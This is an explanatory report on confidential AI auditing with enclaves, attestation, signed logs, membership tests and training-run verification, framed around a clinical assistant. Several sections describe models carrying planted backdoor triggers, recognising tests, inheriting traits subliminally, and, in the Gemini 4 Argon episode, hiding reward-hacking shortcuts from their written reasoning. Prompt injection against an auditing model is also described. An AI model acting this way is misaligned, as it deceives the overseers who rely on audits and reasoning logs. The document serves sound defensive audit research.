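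### Hidden code that can calculate but not communicate

The sixth step deals with a problem that attestation alone does not solve. Google's inference code contains trade secrets, but AVERI had to make sure the code would not copy AVERI's questions and send them out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on even a secret model being built from ordinary operations. The order and size of its layers may be valuable, but each layer only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The parties agree on a list of functions that cannot write to the network or to any place from which data could leave, and a checking program in the enclave confirms that the blacked-out code calls nothing else. The vendor of the clinical assistant could hide how it combines the layers, and the regulator would still know that the hidden part can't open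 a connection. The regulator can hide its grading method in the same way.

The list keeps the questions secret but doesn't guarantee the quality of the answers. Hidden code that uses only permitted operations could recognise certain questions and replace the model's answers with refusals. The regulator must therefore ensure that doctors later use the same code as well as the same weights. The vendor should also receive at most a rounded total score, for the same reason as with reports from an on-premise kit.

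### What the Gemini pilot left unprotected

The pilot did not fully apply this safeguard. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite depends on Google's own versions of some functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or check it against the list. Trask and colleagues say AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

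The attestation also depended partly on Google. The machine's operating system is open source and Google publishes the expected measurements, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because each one requires Google's private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation report.

Enclaves normally protect their users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. The pilot is good evidence that enclaves can prevent accidental leaks, which were one of the main concerns in the pilot, but weaker evidence that they would have stopped Google from reading the questions if it had been determined to. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this one respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft owned neither the model nor the questions.

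Trask and colleagues report no safety scores and do not say how many questions the evaluators asked. Their figure for computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from NVIDIA, not from the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time, and they note that larger models will need enclaves that span many machines.

### Checking that doctors get the audited model

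A vendor could pass the test with one model and give doctors another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a public log to link the tested model to the one doctors receive.

After the test, the enclave signs a statement that contains the result and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into the log, where anyone can read the result without learning the questions. The vendor then has to serve the model from a second enclave, which computes the hash of the weights when the vendor loads them and stops if it differs from the model hash in the log.

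A doctor's software can check the serving enclave's attestation report before it sends a question. The answer comes with another signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, the doctor can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Arc's receipts have a similar purpose, but they depend on the computing parties' honesty, while the signed statement depends on the hardware.

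Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to four bits and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy in the table is for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setting | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
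| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Testing in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The enclave was slower mostly because it had no GPU, since it was only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. A test requiring the clinical assistant to give 1,000 300-token answers would take 45 hours in this enclave and 25 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a GPU might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest it would be lower than that.

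Rounding the model to four bits is a weakness. Schnabl and colleagues let a vendor test a rounded model and serve the original, provided that an enclave did the rounding and signed a statement saying so. The statement proves that the rounded model came from the original but not that the two behave alike, so a dishonest vendor could exploit the difference, as with zkLLMPoT's rounded copy. If GPU enclaves are large enough for the full model, a regulator would have little reason to accept a rounded one.

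Another option is to repeat the audit on enclaves from several chip makers, so that users can rely on the one they trust. But each additional brand increases the risk, because a single broken enclave could leak both the weights and the questions.

Most earlier systems of this kind use a protocol designed for one particular audit. *Cove*, a framework from 2026, provides reusable building blocks instead. Each block is an attested computation, and the parties combine several into a longer audit. For the clinical assistant, one block might test the model and another might serve it to doctors only if it passed. The developers have published the code and demonstrated a complete confidential benchmark on Intel's enclave technology.

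### Looking inside the model without taking the weights

All these tests use only the model's answers. White-box tests inside an enclave are technically similar, but owners are more reluctant to allow them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to model internals is still highly limited and that developers decide who gets it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

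Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a way to offer part of this access. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how an evaluator can record the model's activations, change them to see how the answers change, and calculate which parts of a question influenced an answer most. If the model sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, the evaluator can also see which ones it used. The weights stay in the enclave, and additional software monitors and restricts what the evaluator can take out. The approach resembles the "de facto white-box" access that Tlaie and Farrell described, and Tlaie led the work at Pour Demain.

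The restriction on outgoing data is essential because activations can reveal a lot about a model. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers for every token. For 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each, that comes to about 131 gigabytes, roughly eight times the size of the weights. Xie and colleagues built a close copy of a model's adapter using the activations from only one batch of film reviews. If the evaluator's lie detector runs inside the enclave, only one score per answer has to leave, which is a few kilobytes in total.

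This suits a detector that the evaluator has finished in advance, but not an open-ended investigation. An AI auditor could run one inside the enclave and release a short report. However, a free-text report could leak secrets, so the owner would probably insist on a fixed format, which makes unexpected findings harder to describe.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design, with a standard interface for measurements and controls on releasing the results. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for production, but developers still have to build and test the interface.

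Pour Demain has tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. The evaluator used vLLM-Lens, a tool the UK's AI Security Institute developed for inspecting models while they run. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the enclave platform, put the enclave's overhead at 33% to 38%. Their detailed breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, so the higher figure appears to come from another model.

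Ordinary use of GLM-5.1 in the enclave was only 6.7% slower, which is probably the basis for the "5–7%" in OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). White-box tests slow the model down more because of how the tool copies activations. Normally the GPU records the operations for producing a token and replays them for each new token, with a single instruction from the main processor. A replay skips the code that copies the activations, so the tool switches replaying off. The processor must then send hundreds of separate instructions for every token, and the enclave encrypts this traffic.

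These percentages compare the same software with and without the enclave, so they leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. In the detailed breakdown, one job took almost five times as long with both the tool and the enclave (2.168 seconds) as with neither (0.445 seconds). Switching off the replay caused most of that increase. *vLLM-Lens* describes the tool as only about 20% slower than the standard software, but on a different computer cluster for which the developers had optimised it. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the replay only for the layers under inspection. Even without this change, a fivefold slowdown would be acceptable for an occasional audit.

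### What 1,000 clean answers prove

Suppose the regulator picks 1,000 patients' notes at random, has the assistant summarise them in an enclave, and finds that no summary omits a drug allergy. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, the chance of a clean result is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. If the three hospitals produce 2,000 summaries a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean six omitted allergies a day.

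If a model never fails during testing, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show that the assistant refuses at least 99% of requests for a lethal drug combination, the regulator needs 299 requests without a failure, or 473 if one failure is acceptable. Showing a failure rate of at most one in a million requires about three million answers without a failure. At 300 tokens per answer and the speeds Schnabl and colleagues report, generating them would take about 52 days on a single GPU, or more than 15 years in their enclave without a GPU.

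The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Fifty notes about each of 20 patients provide much less evidence than notes about 1,000 different patients, because the assistant may handle all of one patient's notes in the same way. The bound also applies only to the kinds of questions in the test. If every note came from an adult ward, the test provides little evidence about how the assistant handles children's notes.

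Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best result. A version with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing the allergy test by luck. If a vendor tried 27 such versions, each on a new set of notes, the chance that at least one would pass is about 75%. A public log helps if it records every test, including failed ones.

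### Rare triggers and models that recognise tests

Random sampling can't reliably detect a planted trigger phrase. If the assistant recommends a certain drug only after five particular words, a random sample of notes will almost certainly not contain them. The regulator would correctly conclude that failures are rare in ordinary use, but whoever planted the phrase can cause one at any time. Testing every phrase is impractical because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and checking a million of them per second would take about three million years.

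A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Keeping the questions secret prevents the vendor from training the model on them, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes as especially important, but the model could still notice that they look like test questions. An enclave could even make the test easier to recognise if the assistant normally looks things up in the hospital's record system and can't reach it from inside the enclave.

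The hospitals could reduce this problem by supplying questions that doctors had asked the week before. The vendor would not see them, and the model would be unlikely to treat them as a test. This works for common tasks such as summaries. But doctors rarely ask for a lethal drug combination, so the regulator has to invent those questions, which a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that evaluations need to be hard to game, and that outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access. With access to activations, evaluators might be able to tell that a model had recognised a test. But white-box tools helped little in AuditBench, so a regulator shouldn't treat a clean result from them as proof that nothing is hidden.

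Better tools would not remove the problem entirely. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. But later theoretical work shows that one can sometimes repair a model without first detecting the hidden behaviour. These results apply to much simpler models than the clinical assistant. In practice, Ye and colleagues' safety training made a similar repair for openly harmful requests.

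The regulator could therefore require the vendor to train the assistant further on notes from a trusted source before the test, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. Because this changes the weights, the vendor would have to commit to the repaired model, and the regulator to test that version. If the trigger phrase remains unknown, no test can confirm that the repair worked. The regulator can only check that the extra training took place, for instance with an attestation report from the enclave that ran it.

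## Checking training data that the evaluator may not read

Tests of the finished assistant will probably miss a planted trigger phrase, but the phrase normally appears in the notes used to train the assistant. The regulator isn't allowed to read those notes, but the hospitals could check them, or an agreed program could do so inside an enclave. If neither is possible, the regulator can try to infer from the finished assistant what the notes contained.

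### Checks by the hospitals

A hospital can run a program over all its notes, such as the on-device filter for harmful text described earlier. Staff have to read the notes to find anything the program might overlook, and they will only have time for a sample. If k documents are harmful and staff read a random fraction f of the collection, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

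Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 250 harmful ones. Reading 10,000 documents at random covers 0.1% of the collection, so the chance of finding at least one harmful document is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. Raising that chance to 95% requires reading about 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that takes 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

A single hospital's collection is much smaller. If 30 of its 100,000 notes were planted, staff who read 10,000 would have about a 96% chance of coming across at least one. But they would also have to recognise it. If the readers in the larger example noticed only one harmful document in ten, they would need to read about 1.2 million for the same 95% chance. A planted note that contains an inconspicuous phrase and recommends a real drug may be very hard to recognise on its own.

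The regulator also needs to know that the hospital checked the notes it actually used for training. Many companies publish *datasheets*, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, point out that the provider writes these documents, so readers have to trust that they are accurate. For example, a hospital could train on different notes from the ones its datasheet describes.

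If the hospital has committed to each note separately, the regulator can pick some at random for an inspector to read at the hospital. For this to check the data used in training, the report on the training run must refer to the same set of committed notes. The inspector and the training program may use different kinds of hash, but the enclave system by Chantasantitam and colleagues can sign a statement that both hashes belong to the same dataset.

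### Attested statistics

Some claims about data can be checked by counting alone. For example, a regulator might want half of the patients in the training data to be women, because an assistant trained mostly on men's records could work less well for women. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies how to prove such proportions without revealing the records. The owner has to prove that the data meet the requirement and that the model was trained on those data.

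The proportion check and the training both used secure two-party computation, in which two servers hold shares of the records. The check took about 10 megabytes of traffic. Training took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic, although the networks were tiny. The one for census records had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Nearly all the overhead therefore came from linking the statistic to the model.

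Establishing this link takes much less computation with enclaves, because the regulator can match the hashes in their reports, as described earlier. In Laminator, one enclave signs the proportion together with the dataset's hash, and another trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset and the model.

Laminator's largest test model had about 15 million weights and was trained on photographs of faces. Chantasantitam and colleagues applied the approach to the much larger datasets used for language models. They calculated statistics for BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. When the data fitted into the enclave's memory, hashing and attestation added about four seconds to a 339-minute job. When the data stayed on disk, the job took 577 minutes instead of 332, because the enclave had to hash each record as it read it.

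As with zero-knowledge proofs, none of this shows that the patients in the records exist. Laminator can add signed certificates from outside bodies about the data, such as its origin, but the regulator has to trust the signers. You also can't tell by counting whether the advice in a note is dangerous, since that requires understanding the text.

### An auditor in a box

A language model could read the notes on the regulator's behalf. The "auditor in a box", a prototype from 2026, runs an open model in an enclave to answer a question both sides have agreed on.

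The two sides first sign a *plan* that specifies the exact prompts and short programs to run, the model to use, and what may leave the enclave. Neither side can change the plan alone. Both then send their encrypted data to the enclave. A filter checks that the question is within the agreed scope, the model answers it, and another filter checks the answer before the enclave releases it. In the demonstration, a company asks what share of a user's chat messages concern work and receives only the totals.

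The regulator could ask whether any note recommends a drug without a medical reason, and the plan could restrict the answer to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer can disclose at most one bit of information, even if the model malfunctions. However, 30 such answers can distinguish about a billion cases, enough to single out any patient, so the plan should also limit the number of questions.

If the model raises a false alarm, the hospital can appeal. It can correct a small error in the data, such as a typo, and repeat the check, or propose a second question to clear up the misunderstanding, such as whether the suspicious brand name is the name of a clinical trial. The enclave handles the appeal under rules that both sides have signed. A public log records both failed and successful appeals, because otherwise a dishonest hospital could keep rewording its planted notes until the model stopped objecting.

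The developers expect this process to settle almost every dispute. That seems optimistic for medical notes, since two honest doctors may disagree about whether a prescription was reasonable. A hospital that corrects its notes must also train on the corrected version, or the result will apply to data the model wasn't trained on.

A more serious weakness is *prompt injection*, where the notes contain instructions to the model, for example to ignore the next paragraph. Since the model is open, a hospital could practise on its own copy until it found wording that worked. The developers suggest that the enclave choose at random among several models, so that an attack would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add a secret filter that the other side can't practise on. Both measures should help, but nobody has yet measured how much.

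The model might also reveal sensitive data in its answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, found that this can happen even when a language model runs in an enclave. They trained the model not to repeat sensitive inputs word for word and added a monitor that rewrites answers that paraphrase them. They report that these defences left negligible leakage and lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. The defences would be useful if the regulator needed a written explanation rather than a yes or no.

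The auditor in a box is not ready to handle patients' notes. It runs complete plans in a real enclave, but anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data. A restart may delete plans and data, and no real opponent has tried to break the system. The developers also accept that someone must first work out which questions are worth asking. They propose that an auditor with broad access do this, then return regularly to check that the system still examines the right data. In the hospital example, this auditor could be the inspector who reads the sample of notes.

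### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Without any access to the notes, the regulator has to look for traces of them in the model. A *membership test* estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. They look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong, and calculate how much fine-tuning changed the probability of the correct token:

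d = ln p(tuned) − ln p(base)

The score is the sum of all increases divided by the sum of all decreases. If the increases add up to 1.8 and the decreases to 0.6, the score is 3. A high score is evidence that the text was in the training data, because training on a text tends to make its words more likely even where the model still ranks a wrong word higher.

With the threshold set so that 1% of other texts caused a false alarm, the test recognised 66.3% of the training texts for GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and 46.7% for Llama 2 7B on short news items. The method of fine-tuning made a large difference. On a set of longer news articles, the detection rates at 1% false alarms were:

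| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Texts from a base model's original training data are much harder to recognise. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to calibrate one of the strongest known tests (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Under realistic conditions, the test scored below 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.553 on the largest model, which had about a billion weights.

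One reason is that large models often see each text only once. In a smaller model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning usually passes over the same examples several times, so the hospitals' notes will probably leave clearer traces than the vendor's original data.

A hospital could use a membership test to check whether the vendor had trained on notes it was supposed to delete. But the test requires the text of the note, so it can't find a planted note that nobody suspects. A negative result also means little after LoRA training, because the test then misses most of the texts that were in the training data.

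### What differential privacy hides

Differential privacy limits how well any membership test can work. Let S be the set of all possible weights for which a test answers "yes". The false alarm rate α is the probability that training produces weights in S when the person's record is absent. The definition of differential privacy then gives

detection rate ≤ e^ε · α + δ

With ε = 1 per patient, α = 1% and a negligible δ, the detection rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. This limit holds for every test, including one with full access to the weights and unlimited computing power.

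An evaluator can also use the bound to detect a false privacy claim. If a vendor certified ε = 1 per text and a test recognised 66% of the training texts with a 1% false alarm rate, the certificate would almost certainly be wrong. Failing to recognise the texts would not confirm the certificate, because a better test might succeed.

The limit weakens quickly for groups of records. Each additional patient's record removed can change the probability by another factor of e^ε. With the same values, the maximum detection rate is 7.4% for two patients, 20% for three and 55% for four. For five, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits detection. A test might therefore reveal that hospital C took part in the training even if it couldn't identify any of the hospital's patients.

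The same differential privacy guarantee limits how much one record can influence the model, as in the earlier backdoor example. This partly makes up for what the regulator can't detect. When strong differential privacy makes one planted note hard to detect, it also prevents that note from making a backdoor much more likely. Dozens of planted notes can have a large effect, and the guarantee no longer prevents a test from detecting them, but a test may still miss them.

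### Inferring the subject of the training

The regulator might also try to infer general properties of the data from the weights. Duddu, Das and colleagues tried this for the proportion of women in census data. They trained many networks on data with known proportions, then trained a classifier to recognise the proportion from a network's first layer of weights.

The classifier was perfect when the data contained only women or no women, but much less useful when the proportion of women was near half. When the regulator required 50% women, accepted anything from 40% to 60%, and allowed 5% false acceptances, the classifier approved only 13% of the networks that qualified. Owners could also alter the first layer to deceive it, and training the classifier on such attacks stopped only some of them. Duddu and colleagues therefore propose using it as a first check that takes little computation.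 Owners who fail could ask for the cryptographic check, or the regulator could use that check on a random selection of those who pass.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare language models' activations before and after fine-tuning. They run both versions of a model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data and average the differences at the first few tokens. Adding this average to the tuned model's activations exaggerates what the model learned. When they did this with a model that had learned a preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

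An AI agent that received these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 test models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%. But the test models had learned from very uniform data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average scores fell below the success threshold. Broad training for ordinary conversation left few or no traces.

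For the clinical assistant, the method would probably reveal that the training data were medical, which the regulator already knows. A few dozen planted notes among 100,000 would be much harder to detect.

Other methods start from the model's weights. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) aims to answer any plain-language question about how fine-tuning changed a model. Such answers could eventually help find backdoors, but the paper tests its method only on simple changes.

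Such results are easy to overrate. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a language model may guess a dataset correctly because it knows the popular public datasets, not because it understood the weights. That knowledge would help little with private hospital notes.

### Harmless-looking data that pass on a trait

Even a regulator who could read every note might miss some harmful data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait, as in the number-sequence experiment mentioned earlier.

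Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, leaving out the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

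The original explanation depends on a shared base model. If the teacher and student started from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's answers on any subject can also move its weights towards the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the effect can occur without a shared base but is much stronger with one. The study compared students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students showed the preference more strongly than every control, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from the OLMo model to the Qwen model for any of three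 animals.

The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed it after training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

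*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors and new abilities, as well as traits that would not matter in a hospital, such as a fondness for wolves. Reading the data would be a poor defence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which the transfer depended on a few tokens that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Finding these tokens requires the teacher models. The tokens' effect also depends on the student's starting weights, so the same file could harm one vendor's model but not another's.

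A hospital cannot judge its notes by reading them alone, because it also needs the model, and the vendor who has the model cannot see the notes. They could put both in an enclave, fine-tune a trial copy of the model there and test it for unwanted changes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also describes a way to identify unwanted traits from the student model's LoRA update, using the base model but not the training data. This could suit a regulator who has access to the weights but not the notes.

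Notes that doctors wrote themselves are unlikely to cause this problem, since the known cases involve text or training signals from another model. The risk is greater if an AI system drafted the notes, especially one built on the same base model as the clinical assistant. The hospitals could record which system drafted each note and share that record with the vendor. The vendor could then ask the hospitals to leave out the riskiest notes without having to read any itself.

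## Facts about the training run that the weights do not show

Even if the regulator knows where all the notes came from, it doesn't know how the training program used them. The program determines which answers get rewarded, and a mistake there can make a model harder to supervise without making its answers look worse.

### The Gemini 4 Argon episode

In October 2026, Google described such a mistake in a post titled *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A training program penalised a model for *shortcuts*, ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing software that works only for the examples in the test. According to the post, the program accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

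Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

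Google could find this out because it held the code, the data and the logs. Suppose the same accident happened while hospital A was training the clinical assistant with the vendor's program. The assistant's reasoning would quote patients' notes, so only the hospital could read the logs. Hospital staff would see the assistant mention shortcuts less and less, and might well take this for an improvement. The vendor could discover from its code that the grader received the reasoning, but not what effect this had. To establish the cause, somebody would have to compare the reasoning with the summaries, know what the grader received, and train again without the penalty, and neither party could do all of this alone.

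An enclave can run published code that removes the reasoning before grading. That would have prevented the accident, but only if somebody had anticipated the danger.

### Different data, nearly the same weights

A regulator can't reconstruct the run from the weights, because different runs can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how an owner could exploit this to fake the deletion of data.

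Suppose a patient withdraws consent after the vendor has trained the assistant in an enclave and kept a log of the run. The thorough remedy is to retrain without the patient's notes, but this is expensive, so the vendor might prefer to *forge* the log. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of notes. For one weight, three notes might have gradients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.5. If the third note is the patient's, the vendor looks for other notes whose gradients have the same average, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and logs those instead. Anyone who repeats the step from the altered log gets almost the same weights, even though the patient's note is no longer in the log.

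In a real model, the batches have to match for every weight at once. Forgers therefore try many random batches and keep the closest match. Thudi and colleagues concluded that even a complete log of checkpoints can't prove that a record was absent. The only auditable claim an owner can make is that they used a particular procedure that outsiders can examine.

Later work suggests forging is harder than this implies. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in forged steps with the small differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a step. When forgers replaced a whole batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest differences from honest repetition with two common number formats, and about 100 times with a third, bfloat16.

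Replacing a single example is easier, and it is the case that matters most for a deletion request. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some forged steps had errors about as large as the differences between honest runs, though the attack did not work consistently throughout training. Developers often train language models in bfloat16, but the largest model in these experiments had only 5.7 million weights, so the results don't show whether the attack would work on the clinical assistant.

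Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the problem mathematically. They asked how much of the space of possible records could replace a given record while matching its gradient to within a tolerance ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). Under certain assumptions, the size of that region shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

The number of values that describe a record is d, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, reducing the tolerance to a tenth shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger would therefore almost certainly need unnatural records, which a statistical test might detect, but somebody has to run that test on the notes. The theorem also treats records as points in a continuous space, so it is only a rough guide for text.

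A forger normally works backwards from a finished log. A commitment made during training makes this much harder, because the owner can no longer replace a batch if a patient objects a year later.

### Re-running random parts of the training

With a committed log, a verifier can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. Thudi and colleagues describe an early version of this, *Proof-of-Learning*, in which the trainer keeps intermediate weights, the batches and the settings. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, developed it further:

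1. The trainer publishes the full specification of the run before it starts.
2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each short segment, along with the order of the batches. After each pass through the data, the trainer commits to all of these.
3. Random numbers that did not exist before the commitment determine which segments the verifier will check.
4. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint of each chosen segment, trains on the same batches and measures how far the result is from the committed one.

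If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A hospital's fine-tuning job of about 146,000 steps would have 1,460 segments of 100 steps. If a tenth of the segments were false, checking 30 random ones would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, and would take about 2% of the original work. But if the vendor planted 30 notes in a single segment, the same check would have a 2% chance of finding it. The regulator should probably always check the last segment too, since no later training follows that could weaken the effect of notes added there.

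Nguyen and colleagues tested this on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They also tried to recognise false runs from gradient statistics, without repeating any training. This exposed some kinds of tampering, but only the re-runs caught trainers who copied statistics from a genuine run.

Storage is a practical obstacle. To resume training, the verifier usually needs two further numbers per weight that the program keeps from earlier steps. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of eight billion weights takes 96 gigabytes, and 1,460 such checkpoints take about 140 terabytes. With a LoRA adapter of 3.41 million weights, the total is about 60 gigabytes. Nguyen and colleagues delete the unchosen segments after each pass, which limits the storage but requires the verifier to choose segments during training.

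The record must also include the order of the notes. Thudi and colleagues cite experiments by Shumailov and others in which maliciously ordering only ordinary examples slowed training or taught a model behaviour absent from the data. A public random number, drawn after the hospitals have committed to their notes, can determine the order so that nobody chooses it.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a less computationally intensive test that uses the order of the training data. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), language models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, so a verifier can compare the checkpoints with the claimed sequence without repeating every step. The test is poor at detecting added data because the declared notes leave their usual traces whether or not the trainer also used others.

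### Differences between machines

Because of the rounding differences described earlier, an honest re-run may not give exactly the same weights. Suliman and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a training step on the same GPU, once they turned off automatic performance tuning. On a different type of GPU, the results differed by about 10⁻⁶. A regulator that set its limit at 10⁻⁸, based on differences measured on its own machine, would have rejected an honest hospital.

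One solution is to make every machine calculate identically. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the verifier calculates with higher precision and follows the trainer's rounding decisions. *Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of the operations. It reports that this made training a Llama model with about a billion weights take 1.6 times as long, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 times for the earlier method on GPT-2.

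Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, accept small differences within limits they set beforehand by running the same training on several kinds of GPU. The limits cover the whole distribution of gradient differences, because a single total could hide a large change in a few weights. With fixed settings, they wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals. None of their test attacks succeeded, including one designed to change the model's behaviour while staying within the limits. For the language model Qwen3, verification added 14.3% to the computation, even with checkpoints only every 2,000 steps.

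These methods show that the trainer ran the declared program. They would not have exposed Google's accident if the declared program had included the faulty penalty, because every re-run would have reproduced it. Somebody still has to read the code and recognise the mistake. If the vendor had declared a program without the penalty but run one with it, checking almost any segment would probably have revealed the difference.

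### Who can repeat the training

Anyone who repeats a segment of training needs the program, the weights at the start of the segment and the notes used in it. Su and colleagues give all of these to a committee of verifiers and state that their system offers no data privacy during disputes. That may be acceptable for public data, but the hospitals can't agree to it.

An enclave can take the committee's place. Hospital A could train the assistant on its own machines, then send the enclave encrypted notes for the chosen segments. The vendor would supply the program and the base model, and the enclave would report only whether each segment matched. This would keep the notes from the vendor, and both the notes and the program from the regulator. The hospital would still know the program, having already run it. The full training run could use any number of ordinary GPUs, and the enclave would repeat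 only a few percent of the work. Repeating the work adds less if the training already took place in an attested enclave, though a second enclave with a different maker's chips would reduce dependence on one company.

Liu and Sharma instead run the checker alongside training. The system records fingerprints of the weights and data at every update, and immediately repeats about 1% of the updates. Outsiders receive a certificate that does not disclose the training method, and can use it to check whether the trainer used undeclared data or left out data it claims to have used. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion weights. It made training a two-billion-weight model take at most 19% longer.

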